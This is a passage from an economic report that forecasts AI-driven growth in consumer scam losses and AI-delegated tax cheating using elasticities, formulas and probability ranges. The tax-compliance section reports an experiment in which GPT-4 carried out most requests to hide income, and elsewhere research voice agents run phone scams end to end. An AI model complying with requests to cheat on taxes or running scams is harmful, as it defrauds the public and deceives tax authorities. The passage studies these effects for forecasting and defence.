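| Coursework (number of students who plagiarise) | 0 to −0.02 | No money at stake |
| Consumer scams since 2022, above a 25% trend | Cannot be calculated | −0.06 to −0.4 |
| Stolen refunds, 2016–2018 (against the cost of each stolen dollar) | −0.3 to −0.75 | −1.3 to −1.8 |

The coursework figure assumes that chatbots cut the cost of a ghostwritten essay by at least nine tenths, and it uses the Australian survey in which AI added at most 2 plagiarists to every 55. It doesn't count additional cheating by students who already cheated. We can't calculate an elasticity for robocalls, but an elasticity of −1 would require robocalls to have risen from between 0.8 billion and 3.9 billion a year before internet calling to 58.5 billion in 2019.

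None of these numbers isolates the effect of cost. Spam became cheap to send while hundreds of millions of people were opening email accounts, which would have increased the number of spam messages whatever they cost to send. Filters improved over the same years and led spammers to send more, so part of the −0.5 to −0.7 reflects their response to filters. Losses to scams rose as cryptocurrency spread. In every case defenders reacted to the fraud they saw, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

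Research on policing has the same difficulty. Cities hire officers when they expect crime to rise, so simple comparisons can make police look useless or even harmful. Poor data add to the problem. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2015) compared two official counts of police in 242 cities. The FBI's count for New York in 2003 was 28,614 officers, while the department's own records showed 36,700. Correcting for such errors made the estimated effect of police on crime about five times larger. The errors in our cost figures are surely worse, and because we calculate each elasticity from only two points in time, they could make it too high or too low.

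### How crime responds to the chance of being caught

We don't know what it cost to file a false tax return, but we do know how thieves reacted when fewer returns got through. If the cost of filing stays the same, the cost of each stolen dollar rises as the success rate falls. Between 2016 and 2018 the share of attempted dollars that the IRS paid to thieves fell from about 16 to 4 per cent, so each stolen dollar cost four times as much to obtain. Attempts halved, and losses fell to about an eighth:

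attempts: ln(1 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(4) = −0.5

losses: ln(1 ÷ 8) ÷ ln(4) = −1.5

The same calculation for attempts between 2013 and 2016 gives about −5, because attempts fell by more than half while the success rate barely changed. The IRS changed how it counted during those years, which is a good reason to distrust the −5 and treat the −0.5 as tentative.

Published estimates mostly measure how crime changes with the number of police. Chalfin and McCrary's best estimates are that 1 per cent more police reduces violent crime by 0.34 per cent and property crime by 0.17 per cent, and the natural experiments they review range from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Adding officers raises the chance of arrest only indirectly. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, measures the effect of detection more directly, using an expansion of Denmark's DNA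 register that made registered offenders easier to identify if they offended again. Registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2 per cent.

Measured that way, refund theft looks even more responsive. The share of attempted dollars that the IRS stopped rose from 84 to 96 per cent, or by about a seventh, while attempts halved. That implies an elasticity of about −5 with respect to detection, whereas the same events gave −0.5 with respect to the cost of a stolen dollar. When a defence already stops most attempts, a small percentage gain in detection is a large percentage cut in what gets through. An elasticity from burglary, where most offenders get away with it, therefore can't simply be applied to a payer that blocks nine attempts in ten. A thief also loses far less from a blocked return than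 from an arrest.

Harsher penalties are less effective. *Criminal Deterrence*, a research review by Chalfin and McCrary (2017), reports considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. The record of uncollected robocall fines gives no reason to think fraud is different.

Ordinary taxpayers respond modestly to the threat of detection. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pooled experiments in which tax offices sent people letters or messages. Simple reminders raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about a quarter of recipients. An earlier version of the paper, based on 45 randomised trials, found that messages about audits and penalties raised compliance by 1.5 to 2.5 points more than other messages did. *40 years of tax evasion games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020), which combined laboratory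 data from 70 papers, found that audits and fines have one effect on whether people evade tax and another on how much they evade, so a single elasticity for "cheating" would obscure the difference.

### Where attempts outrun losses

The spam case suggests that cheap technology generally multiplies attempts much more than losses. Spam brought in $200 million a year from 44 trillion messages, or about half a cent per thousand, whereas a postal advertiser needs at least $250 per thousand to break even. Losses probably grew less than attempts because three things stayed scarce: the attention of people willing to respond, approval by whoever checks the claim, and ways to cash out.

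Other cases do not fit this pattern. Americans received only slightly more unwanted robocalls in 2025 than in 2019, yet losses to phone scams were climbing. Older Americans' reported losses rose five times as fast as the number of victims. When the IRS tightened its checks, losses fell much further than attempts.

These exceptions depart from the pattern but still fit the explanation for it. Cryptocurrency made it easier to cash out, so criminals could take more from each victim. Receiving wage forms earlier made false claims easier to catch, so losses fell first and most. Losses seem to depend on the step that most limits the fraud, which has seldom been sending messages.

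An explanation that can be made to fit any outcome after the fact needs a harder test, and comparing Britain with the United States comes closest to providing one. Criminals had the same AI tools in both countries, but up to 2024 fraud losses fell only in Britain, where banks had more reason to stop transfers to fraudsters. This supports the explanation, though the British figures have gaps.

Research on online banking pointed to the cash-out well before chatbots. *Phishing and Money Mules* argues that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules, not stealing passwords. A bank can reverse a transfer out of a hacked account, so the thief needs a mule to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* draws the same conclusion from American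 rules that make banks refund such thefts.

Two fraud specialists at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, have turned this into a general claim. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, argue that a gang can't have large scale, low cost and a widely spread cash-out all at once. Scripts and fake accounts get cheaper per unit as a gang grows. Accounts that can receive money don't, because each needs its own identity check or its own recruit. In simple terms,

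cost per theft = c + m ÷ k

where c is the cost of reaching and persuading a victim, m is the price of a receiving account, and k is the number of payments it takes before the bank closes it. Suppose an account costs $300 and lasts for ten payments, and AI cuts c from $40 to 10 cents. The cost per theft falls from $70 to about $30, or by 57 per cent, although persuasion has become 400 times cheaper.

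A gang can lower m ÷ k by pushing more payments through each account, but that makes the account more conspicuous. He and Loh's detection method relies on this. If 5 per cent of customers use phones with the security restrictions removed, using one is a poor reason to suspect an individual. But a merchant with 200 customers should have about 10 who use such phones, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a merchant with 60 is about 16 standard deviations above the expected number. In one past case of abused discount offers, a warning sign was right 16 per cent of the time on its own, and more than 91 per cent of the time once the researchers looked for merchants where it clustered. The method still caught over 99 per cent of the known fraudsters.

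That result comes from one incident on the company's own platform, and the second incident they tested was harder to score because the police labels were incomplete. He and Loh also say the argument is weaker for cryptocurrency exchanges with lax controls and for goods that software can resell, such as digital vouchers. American scam losses have grown, or could grow, through these channels.

### How to spend when attacks are cheap

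Two recent models ask how defenders should respond when AI lowers the cost of attack. Both concern computer security, and neither uses data on fraud. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's AI has two effects: it makes attacks stronger, and it wears down whatever defence is in place. The model's central formula amounts to

odds of a breach = starting odds × h ÷ (1 + D)

where h is the strength that AI adds to the attack and D is the effective strength of the defence. Start with a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If AI triples the attack's strength and nobody defends, the chance rises to 25 per cent. A defence with D = 4 cuts it to about 6 per cent. If the attacker then learns to evade half of that defence, D falls to 2 and the chance is back at 10 per cent. The defender has paid to stand still.

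In Bono's model, the outcome depends on whether a warning from one target helps protect the others. If the benefit carries over fully, attackers gain nothing from having more targets to choose from. If it doesn't, and the defender has to spread its effort thinly, protection at each target falls towards zero as the number of targets grows. Bono argues, outside the formal model, that organisations will spend too much on their own defences, which mainly divert attackers to someone else, and too little on shared warnings, which help everyone. Spam blacklists, call tracing and the tax industry's data-sharing centre are all forms of shared warning. However, the tax centre's measured benefit was small, so sharing doesn't guarantee large savings.

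*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) compares spending on finding weaknesses early with spending on quick repair. An attacker gives up only when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair exceeds a threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the cost of attacking, so if attacks cost one-eighth as much, the product has to be eight times as high. Deterrence then often costs more than it saves, and the best policy is to accept some breaches and end them fast. In the paper's example with the cheapest attacks, which uses illustrative numbers, all the extra money goes to repair, and this cuts the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10 units.

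For fraud, quick repair would mean freezing a payment or closing a mule account within hours. That can work for bank transfers but not for cryptocurrency, where spending has to go toward stopping payments before they are sent.

A different approach is to make attacks expensive again. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes a system that keeps a suspected AI scammer busy with harmless but costly requests. Whether this would make a scam unprofitable depends on how often it succeeds. If only one conversation in 1,000 led to a payment, a tenfold rise in AI costs would raise the cost of Squire's furniture scam from $15 to $150 per payment, more than the $70 fee. But real victims don't run such systems, so the average cost per conversation would rise that much only if the systems made up a large share of the scammer's conversations.

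### The exception: pandemic unemployment claims

The unemployment case has by far the largest losses in the table, and they came from larger benefits and self-certification, not from new technology. Of the three scarce things, attention was never needed because no victim had to be persuaded, and approval stopped being an obstacle almost overnight. Fraudsters still had to cash out, but payments from a state agency are easier to receive than stolen transfers.

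This implies that forecasters can do better by asking which payers send money quickly on evidence they can't check than by measuring how easy fraud is to attempt. A forecaster who had measured only how easy it was to file a claim would have seen no reason for alarm in March 2020.

AI could create similar conditions without any change in the law. Once photographs are easy to fake, a shop that gives refunds based on a photograph is relying on self-certification, even if it doesn't realize it. The same applies to identity questions that a program can answer and to voices that a bank accepts as proof of identity. The danger is greatest where the payer is slow to notice the losses and therefore slow to add another check.

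GAO estimates that fraud took 11 to 15 per cent of the money, even in programmes where many claimants faced almost no checks. Most of the rest went to people who were entitled to it or had made mistakes. If only one of an institution's several checks stops working, it should lose a smaller share to fraud.

### Does AI belong with these cases?

One reason to think AI is different is that it affects more steps in a fraud. The earlier technologies mainly made one step easier, either reaching people or submitting a form. AI also makes it easier to carry on the conversation that follows, supply the personal details that make a story believable and produce documents that support a claim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that about 87 per cent of the workforce in romance-baiting scams, where criminals befriend victims and steer them into fake investments, handles repetitive text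 conversations. It found that the gangs routinely used AI to translate, polish messages and draft replies, but that full automation was still at the pilot stage. Phone conversations may be automated too, since Squire cites researchers whose voice agents carried out common phone scams from start to finish.

AI also removes signs that detectors relied on. Mass-produced scams reuse the same scripts and web pages, so filters can search for known patterns. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that AI allows far more varied, human-seeming text and behaviour, which makes these filters less effective. Spammers have varied their wording since at least 2008, but they used random words that didn't read like a letter from a person.

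The same study provides the best evidence on the other side. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for signs of how criminals use AI. They found much interest in AI but little disruption from it. Criminals had adopted it mainly in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as junk websites, social media bots and some romance scams. The researchers found no market for AI services that handle the cash-out, although they would have expected one by then if the tools worked.

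Forum users also complained of saturation. Some thought potential romance-scam victims were now talking to chatbots instead, and that people had grown warier of anything that looked automated. "Everyone is trying to do this and most are failing", one wrote about AI-generated influencers. If these complaints are typical, automated conversation makes people's attention scarcer, much as bulk email did.

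This evidence has two weaknesses. The quoted posts end in late 2025, before models could play a scammer for cents. Forums also attract small operators, while Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit the deepfake fraud against companies. One forum user did describe answering targets in real time with a cloned voice, though, and in rare cases on a live deepfake video call. The study is therefore good evidence against an early surge among amateurs, but it is little help in judging what organised gangs can do in 2026.

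Defenders have gained the same tools. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an AI system that talked to real scammers for five months to find out which accounts they wanted money sent to. A bank that learns of a mule account this way can close it before a victim pays, however well the scammer writes. He and Loh's method, which checks where money goes, also still works when the wording of messages gives no clues, because it doesn't use the messages.

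The disagreement comes partly from discussing different steps of a fraud. For bulk messages, spam and robocalls are close precedents, and AI has changed little. For claims backed by documents, the closest precedents are refund theft and unemployment benefits, and the outcome depends on whether the payer can check the claim against another source. Long conversations have no good precedent in the table, so the forecast for them has to rest on reasoning about costs and on the few years of scam figures since 2022, and its range of error is wider than for the other steps.

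## A forecast with numbers

Scams on consumers and false claims by ordinary people need separate models. Both forecasts cover 2027 and 2029, the first and third full years from now. Many of the inputs are assumptions and are labelled as such, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Scams on consumers

The quantity to forecast is the total that people report losing to the FBI's internet crime centre. It was $20.877 billion in 2025, of which fraud made up 85 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The formula is

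losses = 20.9 × G × [1 + (M − 1) × (1 − r)]

where G is the growth since 2025 that would have happened without any further effect from AI, M is the factor by which AI then multiplies losses, and r is the share of those extra losses that the detection response removes.

| Input | 2027 | 2029 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth without further AI effect | 25% | 25% to 2027, then 15% | Past trend; assumption after 2027 |
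| Fall in the full cost of a scam since 2025 | 20% | 50% | Assumption |
| Elasticity of losses | −0.3 | −0.3 | Assumption, guided by past cases |
| Extra losses removed by the detection response | none | 30% | Assumption |
| Reported losses | $35bn | $50bn | Calculated |

Growth of 25 per cent a year, close to the rate since 2022, would take reported losses to $32.7 billion in 2027 and $51 billion in 2029. In the central case, growth slows after 2027 and losses reach $43 billion in 2029, before any further effect from AI. First Orion's forecast for scam calls shows the risk of extending a steep rise for too long. The trend since 2022 includes whatever AI has already done, so M covers only what AI adds after 2025.

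The AI effect depends on how far the full cost of a scam falls and on the elasticity:

M = (cost after ÷ cost before)^elasticity

| Fall in full cost | Elasticity −0.1 | Elasticity −0.3 | Elasticity −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.01 | × 1.03 | × 1.10 |
| 50% | × 1.07 | × 1.23 | × 1.87 |
| 90% | × 1.3 | × 2 | × 8 |

The same table works for attempts, but with a different elasticity. If it is between −0.5 and −0.7, as estimated for spam, a 90 per cent fall in cost would multiply attempts by between 3 and 5. For losses, the estimates from consumer scams since 2022 ranged from −0.06 to −0.4, so −0.3 is towards the high end.

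A 50 per cent fall in full cost by 2029 is a bold assumption. In the earlier example of a gang that pays $300 for each receiving account, AI cut the cost per theft by 57 per cent by making conversation almost free. To get close to that reduction, most gangs would have to automate nearly all their persuasion within three years.

RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. It argues that cybercriminals usually innovate because someone has closed off a source of revenue, rather than because a new technology has appeared. If so, cheaper deception alone will increase fraud only a little, and the elasticity may be nearer −0.1, which would put 2029 losses at $45 billion.

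### When the detection response arrives

The central case assumes a detection lag of three years from the start of 2026, so the response first reduces losses in 2029. Lags in the past cases ranged from about ten months to nine years or more. American policy gives little reason to expect a quick response. *Scams in the U.S. Are at a Record High* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the administration and Congress were still pursuing new options while victims had little recourse.

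Some measures already work on a small scale. Since 2024, the FBI has contacted people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams to warn them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the operation has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million. This reduction is more than $60,000 per victim, but little more than 1 per cent of all losses reported for 2024 and 2025.

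The 30 per cent comes from the refund-theft case, where the tax inspector general's estimate of losses fell by about that much in the first year of the new filters. Here it applies only to the extra losses from AI. A rule making American banks refund victims, as British banks must, would also reduce older kinds of scam. If it removed 30 per cent of all losses, the 2029 total would be $37 billion.

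### Which input matters most for scams

Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their central values gives these results for 2029:

| Input | Favourable value | Losses | Unfavourable value | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without further AI effect, all four years | 10% a year | $36bn | 30% a year | $69bn |
| Fall in full cost | 10% | $44bn | 90% | $73bn |
| Elasticity of losses | −0.1 | $45bn | −0.9 | $69bn |
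| Detection response | Removes 30% of all losses | $37bn | None | $53bn |

The underlying trend changes the forecast most, by $33 billion. A change in cryptocurrency or reporting habits can therefore make the forecast badly wrong even if its argument about AI is right.

The two AI inputs have a much larger effect together than separately. A 90 per cent fall in cost combined with an elasticity of −0.9 gives about $250 billion in 2029, five times the central figure. Gangs would then need a cheap and almost unlimited way to collect money, as well as cheap conversation. The probability of this outcome is perhaps 1 per cent.

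### False claims by ordinary people

The second forecast uses income tax, which has the best experimental and audit data. It estimates how much extra income people hide because they delegate their returns to AI, as a share of all personal income:

extra hidden income = d × c × u

Here d is the share of people who delegate, c is the extra share of income they hide when nobody can check it, and u is the share of income that nobody can check. The formula treats people who delegate as average. If sole proprietors are more likely to delegate than wage earners, its result is too low.

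In the low case, 25 per cent of people delegate. That is an assumption, though it is close to the 26 per cent left over when 74 per cent of participants in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do the task themselves. Participants in the tax game wanted a machine to declare 2.1 points less of their income than a human agent. The share of income that nobody can check, 15 per cent, is also an assumption. It is higher than the 5 per cent or so in Denmark. The result is

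0.25 × 0.021 × 0.15 = 0.08 per cent of income

The high case uses the accuracy-to-profit dial, with which about 85 per cent of people cheated. If between a third and a half of them cheated fully, as Neuroscience News reports, and the others took half of the possible gain on average, the whole group took about 60 per cent of it. People who reported for themselves took at most 5 per cent, so the dial added roughly 55 points. With half of all taxpayers delegating, as in the experiment, the extra hidden income would be

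0.50 × 0.55 × 0.15 = 4.1 per cent of income

That figure is too high even for a high case, because it would hold only if people now declared nearly all the income nobody can check. The IRS estimates that Americans already misreport 55 per cent of income with little or no third-party reporting. If the dial's 55 points apply only to the remaining 45 per cent, c falls to about 25 points and the result falls to 1.9 per cent of income.

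Tax products would also have to offer something like the dial. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in its interview with the researchers, gives a request to "minimize my tax burden" as a real-life equivalent. Participants in the tax game could have written that to the chatbot, but the difference was only 2.1 points.

Starting from the low case, these changes have the following effects:

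| Change to the low case | Extra hidden income |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| 50% delegate instead of 25% | 0.16% |
| 5% of income is uncheckable instead of 15% | 0.03% |
| 30% of income is uncheckable instead of 15% | 0.16% |
| People hide 25 points more instead of 2.1 | 0.94% |

The extra cheating per delegated return affects the forecast far more than the number of people who delegate. It is also the input that software companies control, because they decide whether users enter figures or choose a goal.

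### Compliance and the chance of being caught

The 2.1-point gap is between the shares of income people wanted to hide, 17.1 per cent with a machine agent and 15.0 per cent with a human one, but the agent still has to comply. In the tax game, GPT-4 complied with 61 per cent of requests for full cheating, and human agents with 26 per cent. If those rates held for all the income people wanted to hide, the machine would hide 10.4 per cent of income (0.61 × 17.1) and the human 3.9 per cent (0.26 × 15.0). The gap would grow from 2.1 points to 6.5, and the low case would triple to 0.24 per cent of income.

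The gap shrinks if taxpayers can choose a willing preparer, as the Italian evidence suggests many do. If human preparers complied with these requests as often as the machine, the gap would be 1.3 points. People who used to fill in their own returns needed nobody's agreement, so an AI system that sometimes refuses could make their returns more honest. The central case uses 4 points, about midway between 1.3 and 6.5. This figure is a judgement and rests on an old model.

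The central case assumes that fear of audits and corrections by auditors will remove 10 per cent of the extra hidden income. Better automated checks may not raise that share quickly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found in an experiment that people exaggerated by more when they thought the checker was prone to error, whether or not it was a machine. The paper also expresses doubt that automation will deter tax cheats simply because machines are better at spotting suspicious patterns. The assumed share has little effect on the forecast, since raising it from 10 to 30 per cent would cut the result by less than a quarter.

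For 2027, with 25 per cent of people delegating, the central estimate is

0.25 × 0.04 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.14 per cent of income

For 2029, assuming half of taxpayers delegate by then, the hidden share of income is 0.27 per cent. Assuming, in round numbers, that Americans' total income is $15 trillion and the tax rate on the hidden part is 20 per cent, the lost tax is about $4 billion in 2027 and $8 billion in 2029.

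The same formula can be applied to other claims by changing u. A shop that pays refunds based on a photograph can check almost nothing, so u is close to 1. With the other 2027 inputs unchanged, extra false claims would come to about 0.9 per cent of the value claimed, more than six times the figure for income.

### Ranges and probabilities

These ranges are judgements that start from the calculations above. Each leaves a 10 per cent chance on either side.

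| Forecast | Year | 10% chance of less than | Even odds | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | 2027 | $27bn | $35bn | $48bn |
| Losses reported to the FBI | 2029 | $32bn | $50bn | $85bn |
| Extra hidden income, share of all income | 2027 | 0 | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| Extra hidden income, share of all income | 2029 | 0 | 0.27% | 1.2% |

Losses below $27 billion in 2027 would mean average growth under 14 per cent a year, slower than in any year from 2019 to 2025. Losses above $48 billion would mean average growth of more than 50 per cent a year, which last happened between 2020 and 2022. Reaching $85 billion in 2029 would require growth of 42 per cent a year for four years, about the pace of 2019 to 2022.

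Even short-range forecasts of this series miss by a lot. *2024 sets a record for cybercrime losses* (2025) is a post by a researcher who had predicted losses of $14.5 billion for 2024 one month before the FBI published its figure of $16.6 billion. The prediction was 13 per cent too low, even though the year was already over.

The ranges for hidden income start at zero because the errors that AI prevents could offset the extra cheating or outweigh it.

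### What experts and forecasting platforms expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the closest existing forecast. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and members of the public forecast the same FBI series. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

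| Year | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25bn | $31bn | 24% |
| 2028 | $35bn | $50bn | 43% |
| 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | 52% |

Filling in the missing years at a constant growth rate gives $30 billion to $39 billion for 2027 and $38 billion to $56 billion for 2029. The central forecasts of $35 billion for 2027 and $50 billion for 2029 fall within these ranges. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031 if progress is rapid.

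They reached similar totals with a lower underlying trend and a larger AI effect. Their gap for 2029 is about 46 per cent. If costs fell by 50 per cent and detection did not respond, a gap that large would require an elasticity of −0.55, which is beyond the range estimated from scams since 2022. Many of them cited deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, which make persuasion cheaper or more effective. None of the reasons in the institute's summary concerns the cash-out. However, the slow scenario still includes capable AI, so the gap leaves out part of AI's effect.

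The 24 per cent gap for 2026 is odd because the year was nearly half over when the experts answered, and progress between then and 2030 can't change what scammers stole in 2026. Some experts may have reasoned that if progress were going to be rapid, it would already show in 2026 losses. Others may have given a higher number for the more alarming scenario just because it was more alarming, which would inflate the later gaps too.

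Forecasting platforms have run questions on related subjects. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked in May 2022 whether losses reported to the FBI for that year would reach $9 billion, an increase of 30 per cent. The 35 forecasters gave a final probability of 81 per cent, and reported losses reached $10.3 billion. RAND's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) drew 122 forecasters but was about hacking, and RAND's forecasting site no longer takes forecasts. Neither question covered how much of the crime AI would cause.

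The ranges above imply about a 30 per cent chance that losses in 2027 will exceed the $40 billion Deloitte forecasts.

AI systems could now supply more such forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they are as good at conditional questions, such as how AI progress will affect fraud. Only one version of AI progress will happen, so nobody will observe losses in the other.

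### How much to allow for surprises in AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September, a level Todd had expected only around 2030.

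But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. Fraud losses are more like output and employment than like test scores, because they depend on banks, laws and victims as well as on what a model can do. The forecasting record is therefore better evidence for a wide upper range than for a higher central estimate.

In the scam model, faster progress changes the assumed fall in cost but has no direct effect on the elasticity. If AI cut the full cost by 90 per cent by 2029, losses would be $73 billion, below the $85 billion at the top of the range. The top is higher to allow for surprises in several inputs at once, such as automated persuasion arriving together with an easier way to launder cryptocurrency.

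The expert panel's separate scenarios also remove part of the problem Todd found. An expert who underestimated the speed of AI progress could still be right about losses if progress is rapid. Developments since the survey make the rapid-progress figures more relevant, which is a reason to keep the central forecast for 2029 closer to $56 billion than to $38 billion.

### How to score the forecasts

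The FBI's annual report, which usually appears in April, will show whether the scam forecast was right. The report for 2027 is due in spring 2028 and the one for 2029 in spring 2030. The test should use the first published total, without later revisions or adjustments for underreporting.

Loss totals adjusted for unreported fraud are too uncertain to score forecasts against. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC put true 2025 losses for people aged 60 and over at anywhere from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion. With a range that wide, a scorer could make almost any forecast look right by choosing which adjustment method to use.

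The Brier score is a standard way to mark probabilities:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 2027 forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of losses above $27 billion, 50 per cent above $35 billion and 10 per cent above $48 billion. If losses are $40 billion, the three scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.09. If they are $50 billion, the last score is 0.81 and the average rises to 0.36. A forecaster who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25 in both cases. On the same scale, the Good Judgment crowd scored 0.04 in 2022.

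Two other series can show whether a jump in the total from the FBI's internet crime centre is only a change in reporting. One is the FTC's yearly total, and the other comes from police records. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace NIBRS 2024* uses those records to put the amount stolen online in 2024 at over $2.1 billion, nearly all of it by fraud. That is about an eighth of the losses reported to the centre, so the direction of change is more useful than the level. If the centre's total rose by half while the other two stayed flat, the rise would more likely come from more complaints than from more fraud.

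Loss totals cannot show how much AI contributed. In 2027 the central case differs from the plain trend by 7 per cent, about half the error in that one-month-ahead forecast. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about worldwide figures. It estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and finds the data too incomplete to reveal a gradual rise caused by AI. It suggests watching other signs, including what criminals say on forums and how many people fraud operations employ. If scam compounds cut their workforce while losses kept rising, that would be better evidence of automation than any loss total.

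The added losses could still be large. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that direct losses by individuals make up about $200 billion of the worldwide total. In the central case, AI raises losses by 16 per cent in 2029, which would add $32 billion a year if the same increase applied everywhere.

The forecast for hidden income will be harder to score. The proper test is the IRS's random audits, but results for 2029 may not appear until well into the 2030s. The audits also can't detect a change as small as 0.27 per cent of income, though they could rule out the high case of 1.9 per cent.

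Two quicker series cover other kinds of false claim:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that the Association of British Insurers' count of detected fraudulent claims for 2027 will exceed 130,000, about a third more than in 2024.
- The next round of the Australian survey of student plagiarism is due in 2029. Despite the steady decline so far, there is a 30 per cent chance that the share of students who admit to any plagiarism, including copying from AI, will be above the 57 per cent of 2024.
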